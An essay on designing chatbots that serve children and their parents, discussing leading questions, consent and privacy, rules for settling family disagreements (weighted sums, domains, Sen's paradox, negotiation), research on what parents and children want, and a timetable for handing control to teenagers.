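A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could also ask a child about a wish again later. Suppose Mira writes, after a quarrel about a service, that she wants to leave her religion. The chatbot could respond then, and ask a week later how she feels about it. If she is still thinking about leaving after a month, in calm moments as well as angry ones, and can explain why, her wish is probably settled. It probably wasn't settled if she has forgotten about it.

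Samuel and Bryant's experiment suggests that a child who is asked again may take the second question as a sign that her first answer was wrong. The chatbot can reduce this risk by explaining why it is asking, for example that people sometimes change their minds, and by saying that either answer is fine. It should also ask again equally often whichever answer a child gives. If it questions Mira again whenever she says she wants to leave, but never when she says she is happy to stay, it will overcount settled believers.

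Allen and colleagues draw a firmer line in medicine. They define *persuasion* as giving someone reasons, *coercion* as using threats or force, and *manipulation* as influencing a person by managing information or exploiting psychological biases. They think a chatbot that keeps prompting a young patient to reconsider a refusal would probably be coercive, because it can go on for ever and wear her down. "Pestering" might be a better word, since the chatbot threatens nothing. The worry is still sound, because a human doctor eventually has to see the next patient and a chatbot doesn't.

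### When the chatbot plants the answer

The greater danger is that the chatbot's questions create the wish it then reports as the child's. If it asks Mira whether she feels trapped by her family's religion, it suggests both a feeling and a word for it. "You wouldn't want to upset your parents, would you?" is also a leading question, but it pushes her the other way. An open question such as "What has been on your mind about it?" lets her describe it in her own words.

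Adults are vulnerable to this too. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had a chatbot ask some of them misleading questions and confirm their wrong answers. Those people formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not interviewed, and they still had them a week later. This matters for the test of time, since a settled wish may have lasted a month because a chatbot suggested it and kept returning to it.

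Children may find it particularly hard to disagree with a machine. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked children aged seven to nine to judge which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, the children got 87% right. When a group of small robots gave wrong answers first, this fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults in the same experiment did not follow the robots. Allen and colleagues write that young children tend to treat digital agents like people and have a limited understanding of attempts to persuade them.

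Developers can test whether a chatbot's questions influence children's answers. They could write a simulated teenager with fixed views, have the chatbot interview her with the questions in different orders, and check that its summary stays the same. With real users, they could randomize which option the chatbot mentions first. If children's answers depend heavily on the order, the way the chatbot asks is partly shaping them. The chatbot should also record the child's own words and let her correct any summary before it passes anything on.

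### Parents and privacy during the conversation

Allen and colleagues would generally require a parent's permission before anyone under 16 uses a medical chatbot of this kind, and suggest that younger children might use it with a parent. Patients aged 16 or 17 would decide for themselves whether to use it, and their parents would need their consent to take part. A patient under 16 whom doctors consider Gillick competent could decide whether to involve her parents.

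When a parent and child use the system together, a mother can explain what her five-year-old means by "the bad tummy", but an 11-year-old may not admit to being afraid in front of her mother. Many children should probably spend some time using it with a parent and some time using it alone. Allen and colleagues would also have the software flag signs of pressure for a doctor to look at, such as a child who asks to change her earlier answers after a family discussion, or a parent who won't let a child use the system alone when she is old enough to. Either could be innocent, since a family discussion can legitimately change a child's mind.

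In their design, doctors can read the conversations, and the chatbot tells the family so at the start. If a patient too young to decide alone asks the chatbot to keep something from her parents, it suggests that she talk to her doctor and alerts the medical team. This rule is reasonable in a hospital, where a known doctor will follow up. It works badly for a general chatbot, which has no medical team and can do little more than tell a child beforehand who might see her answers.

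### Asking children about the rules for AI

These methods can also help set rules for children in general. In February 2025, about 150 children aged 8 to 18 met in London for a Children's AI Summit organised by Queen Mary University of London and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Their views went into a manifesto addressed to governments and companies. In Lundy's terms, the event gave them space and voice. It is less certain that they had an audience, because most people who write chatbot rules work elsewhere, and the manifesto alone is not evidence that it influenced any of them. Children who attend a summit are also likely to be more confident and better connected than most.

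A choice experiment could reach many more children and produce results a company can use directly. Suppose a survey shows teenagers pairs of alert systems. When two systems differ only in whether the chatbot warns the teenager before it contacts anyone, 80 out of 100 choose the one that warns. When they differ only in whether the alert goes to a parent or to an adult the teenager has named in advance, 65 out of 100 choose the named adult. By the formula above, the first gap is 1.39 and the second is 0.62, so the warning matters more than twice as much to these teenagers. These numbers are invented, but 11-year-olds have managed choice tasks about illness that are at least as hard. Parents could answer the same questions separately, which would show where the two groups disagree before anyone has to decide whose preferences to follow.

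If the company recruited teenagers for the survey only through their parents, as the British health researchers did, it would hear least from those whose parents are dangerous or uninterested. Those teenagers could lose the most from an alert that goes to the wrong person, so the company should also recruit through schools, youth services and helplines.

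## Combining the child's and the parents' wishes in one system

Family members can disagree even when everyone's wishes are fully known. Mira wants frank, private answers about leaving her religion, and her parents don't want the chatbot to discuss the subject with her at all. One system cannot satisfy both, so its designer needs a rule for disagreements. The rule could add up the two sides' wishes, let each side decide certain matters, or require them to negotiate.

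### Adding up the two sides

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Each side scores a response, with zero meaning that they don't care either way, and the system calculates:

*value = w × child's score + (1 − w) × parents' score*

The weight *w* is the child's share of the decision. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises as she gets older. The system gives the response if the value is above zero and blocks it if the value is below zero. Suppose Mira gives a frank answer about leaving her religion +6:

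| Mira's weight | Parents' score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Block |
| 0.7 | −8 | 4.2 − 2.4 = +1.8 | Allow |
| 0.7 | −20 | 4.2 − 6 = −1.8 | Block |

The rule is attractive because it counts a child's wishes before she is old enough to have the final say, and gives strong feelings more influence than mild ones. But in the last row, Mira's parents get their way by reporting a bigger number. They may have realised how much the subject upsets them, or they may be exaggerating, and the system cannot tell which. This puts honest parents at a disadvantage, and Mira will soon learn to exaggerate too, by answering +50.

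Capping the scores does not solve this. If nobody can go beyond 10 in either direction, each side's best tactic is to report the most extreme score allowed. The value becomes 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 20*w* − 10, which is positive whenever *w* is above 0.5. Whoever has the larger weight would then win every dispute, however little they cared about it. Economists have designed schemes that give people a reason to report honestly by charging them for the effect their reports have on others, but these don't work in a family where the parents have nearly all the money.

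Even if everyone answered honestly, the two sides' scores would have no common scale. Mira might tend to use small numbers. If she had expressed the same feeling as +12, equal weights would give 6 − 4 = +2 and the system would answer her question. Doubling all her scores reverses the result without changing what she wants or which of her wishes matter most to her. The choice experiments that health economists use don't solve this, because they compare a person's wishes with each other, not with somebody else's.

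The parents' score of −8 may also combine two things, say −5 for their own distress and −3 for their judgement that early doubt would be bad for Mira. On Dwyer's view, only the judgement should count. With equal weights, the value is then 3 − 1.5 = +1.5, and the system answers.

Finally, somebody has to decide how quickly *w* rises. With scores of +6 and −8, the system switches from block to allow when *w* passes 0.57. If *w* rises steadily from 0 at age 6 to 1 at 18, the switch happens when Mira is about 12 years and 10 months old. If *w* starts rising at birth instead, it happens at about 10 years and 3 months. The gap of about two and a half years comes entirely from the choice of starting age, not from anything in the family's situation.

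A designer could instead give each side 10 points to divide among all their concerns, so that exaggerating one concern leaves fewer points for the others. But parents usually have many worries. If they put 2 points each on strangers, sleep, sex, schoolwork and eating, Mira could put all 10 of hers on secretly eating less and outweigh their 2. No designer should accept that result, so at least some safety rules have to stay outside the calculation.

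### Giving each side its own decisions

Under a domain rule, the child decides some matters, the parents decide others, and fixed safety rules settle a few that neither can change. ChatGPT already works partly like this. A linked parent can set Quiet Hours, a teenager can end the link, and neither can unlock instructions for suicide. A domain rule doesn't require anyone to report how strongly they feel, so no one gains by exaggerating.

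However, many real questions fall into several domains. Suppose Mira asks whether she can break the family's religious fast because she feels faint. If she decides about religion, her parents decide about meals, and health is a safety matter, all three rules apply. Each side also has a reason to assign a dispute to a domain it controls. Her parents could call a late-night conversation about God a bedtime issue, and Mira could call it a religious one.

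There is a deeper problem even when the boundaries are clear. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen considered rules for choosing among options on the basis of people's rankings. He asked for three things:

- The rule must be able to pick an option whatever the rankings are.
- At least two people must each have the right to settle at least one private choice.
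- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher.

Sen proved that no rule can do all of this. His example involved two people and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and it adapts easily to a family. A father and his 15-year-old daughter have one copy of a novel that he finds indecent. He would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let her. She wants to read it, but she would rather he did, because she thinks it would broaden his mind.

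| | Father | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Father reads it |
| Middle | Father reads it | Daughter reads it |
| Worst | Daughter reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the father and daughter each have the right to decide what they read. The father would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so under his right, "nobody" ranks above "father". The daughter would rather read it than have nobody read it, so under her right, "daughter" ranks above "nobody". But both would rather the father read it than the daughter, which ranks "father" above "daughter". Every option now ranks below another, so the rule cannot pick any. If they both use their rights, he leaves the book alone and she reads it, although both would have preferred him to read it.

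The conflict arises because each cares about what the other reads. It would disappear if they cared only about their own reading, but family members usually care about each other's lives. If a system tries both to respect private choices and to find settings that everyone prefers, the two aims will therefore sometimes conflict.

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights. The father could promise to read the novel if his daughter promises not to. Each would then be tempted to cheat, so they might ask the system to lock her copy. This is fine if she really agrees, but a child who depends on her father may find it hard to refuse. Sen later explored letting people choose not to have their preferences about other people's lives counted. This is more convincing for a nosy neighbour than for a father, who is responsible for his daughter and may have good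 reasons to worry about what she reads. The designer still has to decide how much of that responsibility remains when she is 15, which the domains were supposed to settle.

### Negotiating limits that expire

Under a negotiation rule, the system proposes an arrangement, each side gives reasons for or against it, and any limit ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Driscoll and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots. The child has privacy by default, and a parent who wants to see more must state a purpose and a period. The family keeps a revisable record of who can see what, why and for how long. If something worrying happens, the chatbot alerts the parent and suggests a brief talk with the child. The parent's access can then increase if necessary, but the chatbot tells the child about any change, and access returns to the minimum once the worry has passed. The researchers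 did not test this proposal.

Suppose that Sam, who is 15, has started getting poor marks, and his father asks to read all his chats. The system asks what the father wants to find out, and he says he wants to know whether Sam is studying. It proposes a weekly summary of study time for six weeks, with no access to the conversations. Sam objects that he does most of his maths on paper, so they agree that he will show his father that work as well. After six weeks the summaries stop unless his father gives a new reason. By then they can see whether Sam's marks have improved, which gives them evidence to discuss that a score of −8 would not have provided.

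The expiry date matters because people rarely change settings they have forgotten. A father who turns on full monitoring when his son is 12 may never think about it again, and the boy may be afraid to raise it. If the setting expires, whoever wants to keep it has to justify it again.

Negotiation also needs a rule for what happens when people don't agree. If the father keeps full access until they reach a deal, he can reject every proposal, and so can Sam if he keeps full privacy. A sensible fallback would keep safety protections in place during a dispute and otherwise keep the child's conversations private. The domains still apply by default, but negotiation lets a family depart from them by agreement and make trades, such as a later bedtime in exchange for the weekly summary.

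The larger worry is that a parent and child don't negotiate as equals, even when a system gives both the same features. Akter, Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight*, gave 19 pairs of parents and teenagers an app that let each see which apps the other had installed and what those apps could access. Both liked the openness, but the teenagers were less keen on joint oversight than their parents were, and felt it was not their place to monitor their parents.

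A chatbot that mediates could also favour whoever argues better or pays for the subscription. With small children, the software may do better to help the parent and leave the conversation to the family. In *PACEE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed an assistant that coaches parents of three- to six-year-olds through conversations about feelings but does not talk to the child. All five parents they interviewed while designing it wanted to keep the leading role. A similar tool could help Sam's father ask him about his marks without starting a fight.

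### What parents say they want

The best recent evidence about what parents want from chatbots comes from the 24 interviews by Driscoll and colleagues. For each simulated exchange that worried them, parents explained how they would change the reply and what they would want to know about it. They could ask for several kinds of access.

| What parents wanted | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Alerts about worrying activity | 20 |
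| Full transcripts afterwards | 13 |
| Summaries | 8 |
| To sit with the child throughout | 1 |
| To check in from time to time | 1 |

Most parents wanted to hear about problems, but just over half also wanted to be able to read everything. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for transcripts, and some expected to monitor less as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to ask what the child meant, and ten wanted it to refer the child to her parents or to family guidance.

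How much access parents wanted depended more on their child's age and personality than on the topic, which makes it harder to persuade them to accept a domain rule. A mother who asks for transcripts because her son is impulsive will probably want all of them, including the ones about his feelings for a classmate. The replies parents wanted did vary by topic, so they may accept a domain rule more readily for what the chatbot says than for what they can see.

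Parents also want children to stay in charge of some things. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. The researchers described a hypothetical chatbot that would join in pretend play and showed the parents two storyboards of difficult situations. Parents could imagine the AI playing a character or suggesting ideas, but they wanted the child to lead the game and use her own imagination. One said, "It's important for the kids to grow their own muscles".

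Eight of the ten parents expected a child's use of technology to create new work for them, because they would have to supervise it, and nine worried that AI would weaken children's relationships with people. Half were generally negative about the idea. In effect, their answers let the child decide what happens in the story and the parent decide whether the AI may take part. Nine of the ten had graduate degrees and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, so parents with less time or money to supervise might divide these decisions differently.

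### What children say they want

Researchers have asked children about these controls much less often. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) designed one AI agent to serve everyone in a household. They held a two-hour online workshop with 12 people, including three children aged 8 to 12, and later tested a prototype with 36 people, including eight children aged 10 to 15. The children in the workshop wanted the agent to take turns fairly when people's requests conflicted. In interviews about earlier problems, one child said the AI "only listened to my dad and ignored my ideas" when the family was planning a film night. Another was embarrassed when an assistant answered a private question aloud, and wanted it to check first that it was all right to speak. A third wanted hints with homework instead of answers.

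Parents asked for control over what their children saw. The finished prototype sends them a report on their child's use at nine every evening, plus instant alerts about subjects such as sex, drugs and self-harm. The child who wanted to keep a question private might not welcome the evening report. So a system can give a child her turn choosing a film while giving her parents most of the power over her privacy.

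The 36 participants rated the prototype 4.2 out of 5 on average, but most of them were adults. The reported fairness score is also inconsistent, at 90% in the abstract and 82% in the introduction. The study is more useful as a record of what a few children asked for than as proof that the agent was fair.

A much larger body of work suggests that adults' control often grows at children's expense. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18, published from 2019 to 2026. They had to add a category for control, agency and power to an existing list of the risks that generative AI poses to young people. Some systems in these studies restricted children's activities or favoured their parents' decisions, and young people wanted to be able to challenge automated decisions. In research on a communication aid for autistic children who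 speak very little, parents sometimes physically guided the child's choice, so it was unclear whose choice it was.

The review also describes tools that give children more control. In one design, the child's chatbot needs her consent before it passes information to her parent's chatbot. Children don't seem to want absolute secrecy, though. In one of the studies, they said that someone other than the chatbot should know about an immediate danger. They don't always favour freedom either. Some young people who helped design AI for schools proposed surveillance and punishment, perhaps because that was the kind of school system they knew.

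There is very little evidence about which controls work. Saha and colleagues counted 52 protective measures, of which researchers had evaluated only 13, while 24 had only been proposed. None of the studies tested a safeguard after children had had time to find ways around it. The review mainly covers research on how people use computers, so it may miss tests by companies or doctors. But a company introducing negotiated limits now would have almost no published results to guide it, and should expect to change the design after watching families use it.

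### Power that a child can challenge

Weights, domains and negotiation are all ways of deciding whose wish should prevail. Bagattini focuses instead on the kind of power adults hold over a child while they decide. He starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom as non-domination. Under this theory, a daughter is unfree if her father could read her messages whenever he liked, even if he never does.

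Bagattini thinks this improves on both main positions in the debate about paternalism. Brighouse treats a child's voice as consultative, which Bagattini thinks turns it into useful information for adults and gives her no protection if they ignore it. Archard similarly objects that learning about a child's life from her views is different from giving those views weight. Grill holds that the reasons for respecting a child's choices are the same in kind as those for respecting an adult's, and differ only in strength. Bagattini agrees that overriding a child has a moral cost, but objects that Grill does not explain how to organise adult authority so that it protects children without becoming arbitrary. He also thinks Grill's view gives children too little protection from platforms designed to exploit their impulses. Bagattini's criticism of Brighouse is a little harsh, because Brighouse requires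 adults to act in good faith for the child, though good faith is hard for a child to check.

Pettit's theory needs some changes before it fits children, since it tends to postpone their right to challenge decisions until adulthood. Bagattini adds Eekelaar's point that children have interests besides safety and Godwin's that age alone does not prove incapacity. A child therefore gains this right in stages, and her view counts for more as she shows more understanding. Any interference with her must meet Bagattini's conditions for monitoring: open and justifiable rules, a proportionate aim and a way to object. It must also last for a limited time and loosen as she develops.

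He divides responsibility among parents, the state and platforms. Parents should discuss everyday decisions with their children and take their views seriously, shifting from protection in early childhood towards privacy and self-expression in adolescence. The state should protect children from domination by parents or by companies, and provide independent bodies to hear complaints, such as a children's ombudsman. Platforms should use children's input in designing and running their products.

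Bagattini answers two objections. The first is that a theory about citizens and governments does not fit families, which depend on love and where small children need guidance they cannot dispute. He replies that non-domination limits care but does not replace it, because even loving acts can dominate a child if they are arbitrary. The second is that children cannot challenge power as adults do, so the procedure will be a pretence. He concedes that a feedback form is not a real check on anyone, and concludes that institutions have to find forms of challenge that work for children. This reply is fair in principle, but it leaves nearly all the practical work to others.

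A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that parents could follow a nearly perfect procedure and still keep a child from ideas that most philosophers of parenthood think she should be able to meet. Mira's parents could publish a rule that the chatbot must never discuss religious doubt, give their reasons, renew the rule every three months and listen patiently to her complaints. Bagattini can say that such a rule is disproportionate and does not respond to her interests, but then somebody has to decide what her interests are, and she and her parents disagree about that. Non-domination therefore cannot be the whole standard. It is most useful for deciding how adults should use whatever authority they turn out to have.

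### Notice, reasons and appeal

A designer could turn this account into requirements for a guardian AI. The first is notice, which means that a child should be able to see on one page every limit on her account, who set it, when it ends and what her parents can see. Parents may object, correctly, that some teenagers will use this information to avoid the limits. A company can reasonably keep private how it detects danger, but it can still tell the child that alerts exist and what they are for. Secret limits are worse in the long run because she cannot object to a limit she doesn't know about, and she may stop trusting her parents altogether when she finds out.

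A parent who sets a limit should also give a reason that the child can read. A reason such as "You have been up past one every night this week" gives the child something to answer or change. Similarly, an older participant in the household-agent study said he would feel better if the AI explained why it had helped his grandson with a game before dealing with his medication reminder. Tired parents may just pick the first reason on a menu, so the system should ask for reasons only for serious limits, such as blocking a subject or giving parents access to the child's conversations, and not for an ordinary bedtime.

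Appeal is the hardest requirement to meet because someone other than the parent has to hear it. A relative or school counsellor may know the child well but be reluctant to offend her parents. A reviewer at the company is easier to reach, but works for a business with its own interests. An ombudsman would be more independent, though most countries don't have one for these disputes. A workable system might begin with an adult chosen by the parent and child together, and send only serious disputes to an independent reviewer. During an appeal, the limit should stay in place unless it blocks health information or a way to get help.

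Critics will say that this lets strangers interfere in the family and teaches children to take disputes with their parents to outsiders. The danger is real, and officials have a history of interfering in minority families, which is a good reason to keep the reviewer's power small. The reviewer should be able to end a limit within the product, but not to punish the parents or make them keep the product. Sam could appeal against his father reading all his chats, but not against having to put his phone away at dinner.

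A large provider could afford to review children's appeals. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly teenage users appealed each year, and each case took half an hour, the 100,000 cases would take 50,000 hours, or the work of about 28 full-time reviewers. Even ten times as many would be affordable for a company with a billion users. The bigger problem is that parents who dislike appeals can move their child to a stricter product that doesn't offer them, or ban chatbots altogether. Appeals will therefore protect children best if the law requires every large provider to offer them, though even then they can't help a child whose parents take her phone away.

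### A timetable for handing over control

Finally, the system needs a plan for ending parental control. A guardian AI could hand over decisions to the child in stages, on dates the family knows from the start. ChatGPT instead keeps the same settings from 13 to 17 and drops most of them at 18. The ages below are only an illustration.

| Matter | Under 13 | 13 to 15 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about religion or politics | Parents may ask to answer first | Teenager gets an honest answer, and parents may add their own view | Teenager decides |
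| Hours of use | Parents decide | Parents decide after hearing the teenager, for up to three months at a time | Teenager decides, and parents may suggest limits |
| What parents can see | General topics and time spent | Alerts about serious danger, plus anything the teenager has agreed to share | Alerts about serious danger |
| Methods of self-harm or extreme dieting | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

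Because reasoning matures earlier than self-control, a 14-year-old can have a large say over which ideas she explores while her parents still decide whether she uses a chatbot at two in the morning. If her parents let her control her hours from 16, while still being able to advise her, she has two years to practise managing them before she leaves home.

Any handover date will be wrong for some children. A 16-year-old who sleeps four hours a night may not be ready to set his own hours, and a 13-year-old may have managed hers sensibly for a year. The dates should therefore decide only who has to make the case for an exception. After a handover date, a parent who wants to keep a limit must give a reason and can extend it for, say, three months, subject to appeal. Before the date, a teenager can ask for control and try it for a month. The system then assesses a child closely only when somebody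 asks for an exception, which is less intrusive than testing every child's capacity.

Some parents will object to a company deciding when their authority should shrink, and the objection is reasonable. The timetable should come from public rules or from a choice each family makes at the start, not from what suits the company. Families could choose somewhat earlier or later dates, but they should not be able to choose "never", because a parent who plans to keep full control until the day before a child's 18th birthday has no plan for teaching her to manage without it.

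The parents of Mira, who is 14, could ask the chatbot not to bring up leaving the faith unless she does, and to mention that they would like to talk with her about it. She would see both instructions and her parents' reason for them, and could appeal if the chatbot began avoiding her questions. Both instructions would end when she turned 16 unless she wanted to keep them. At 18, her parents should lose all access, and she should get the full record of the limits, reasons and alerts on her account and be able to delete it.
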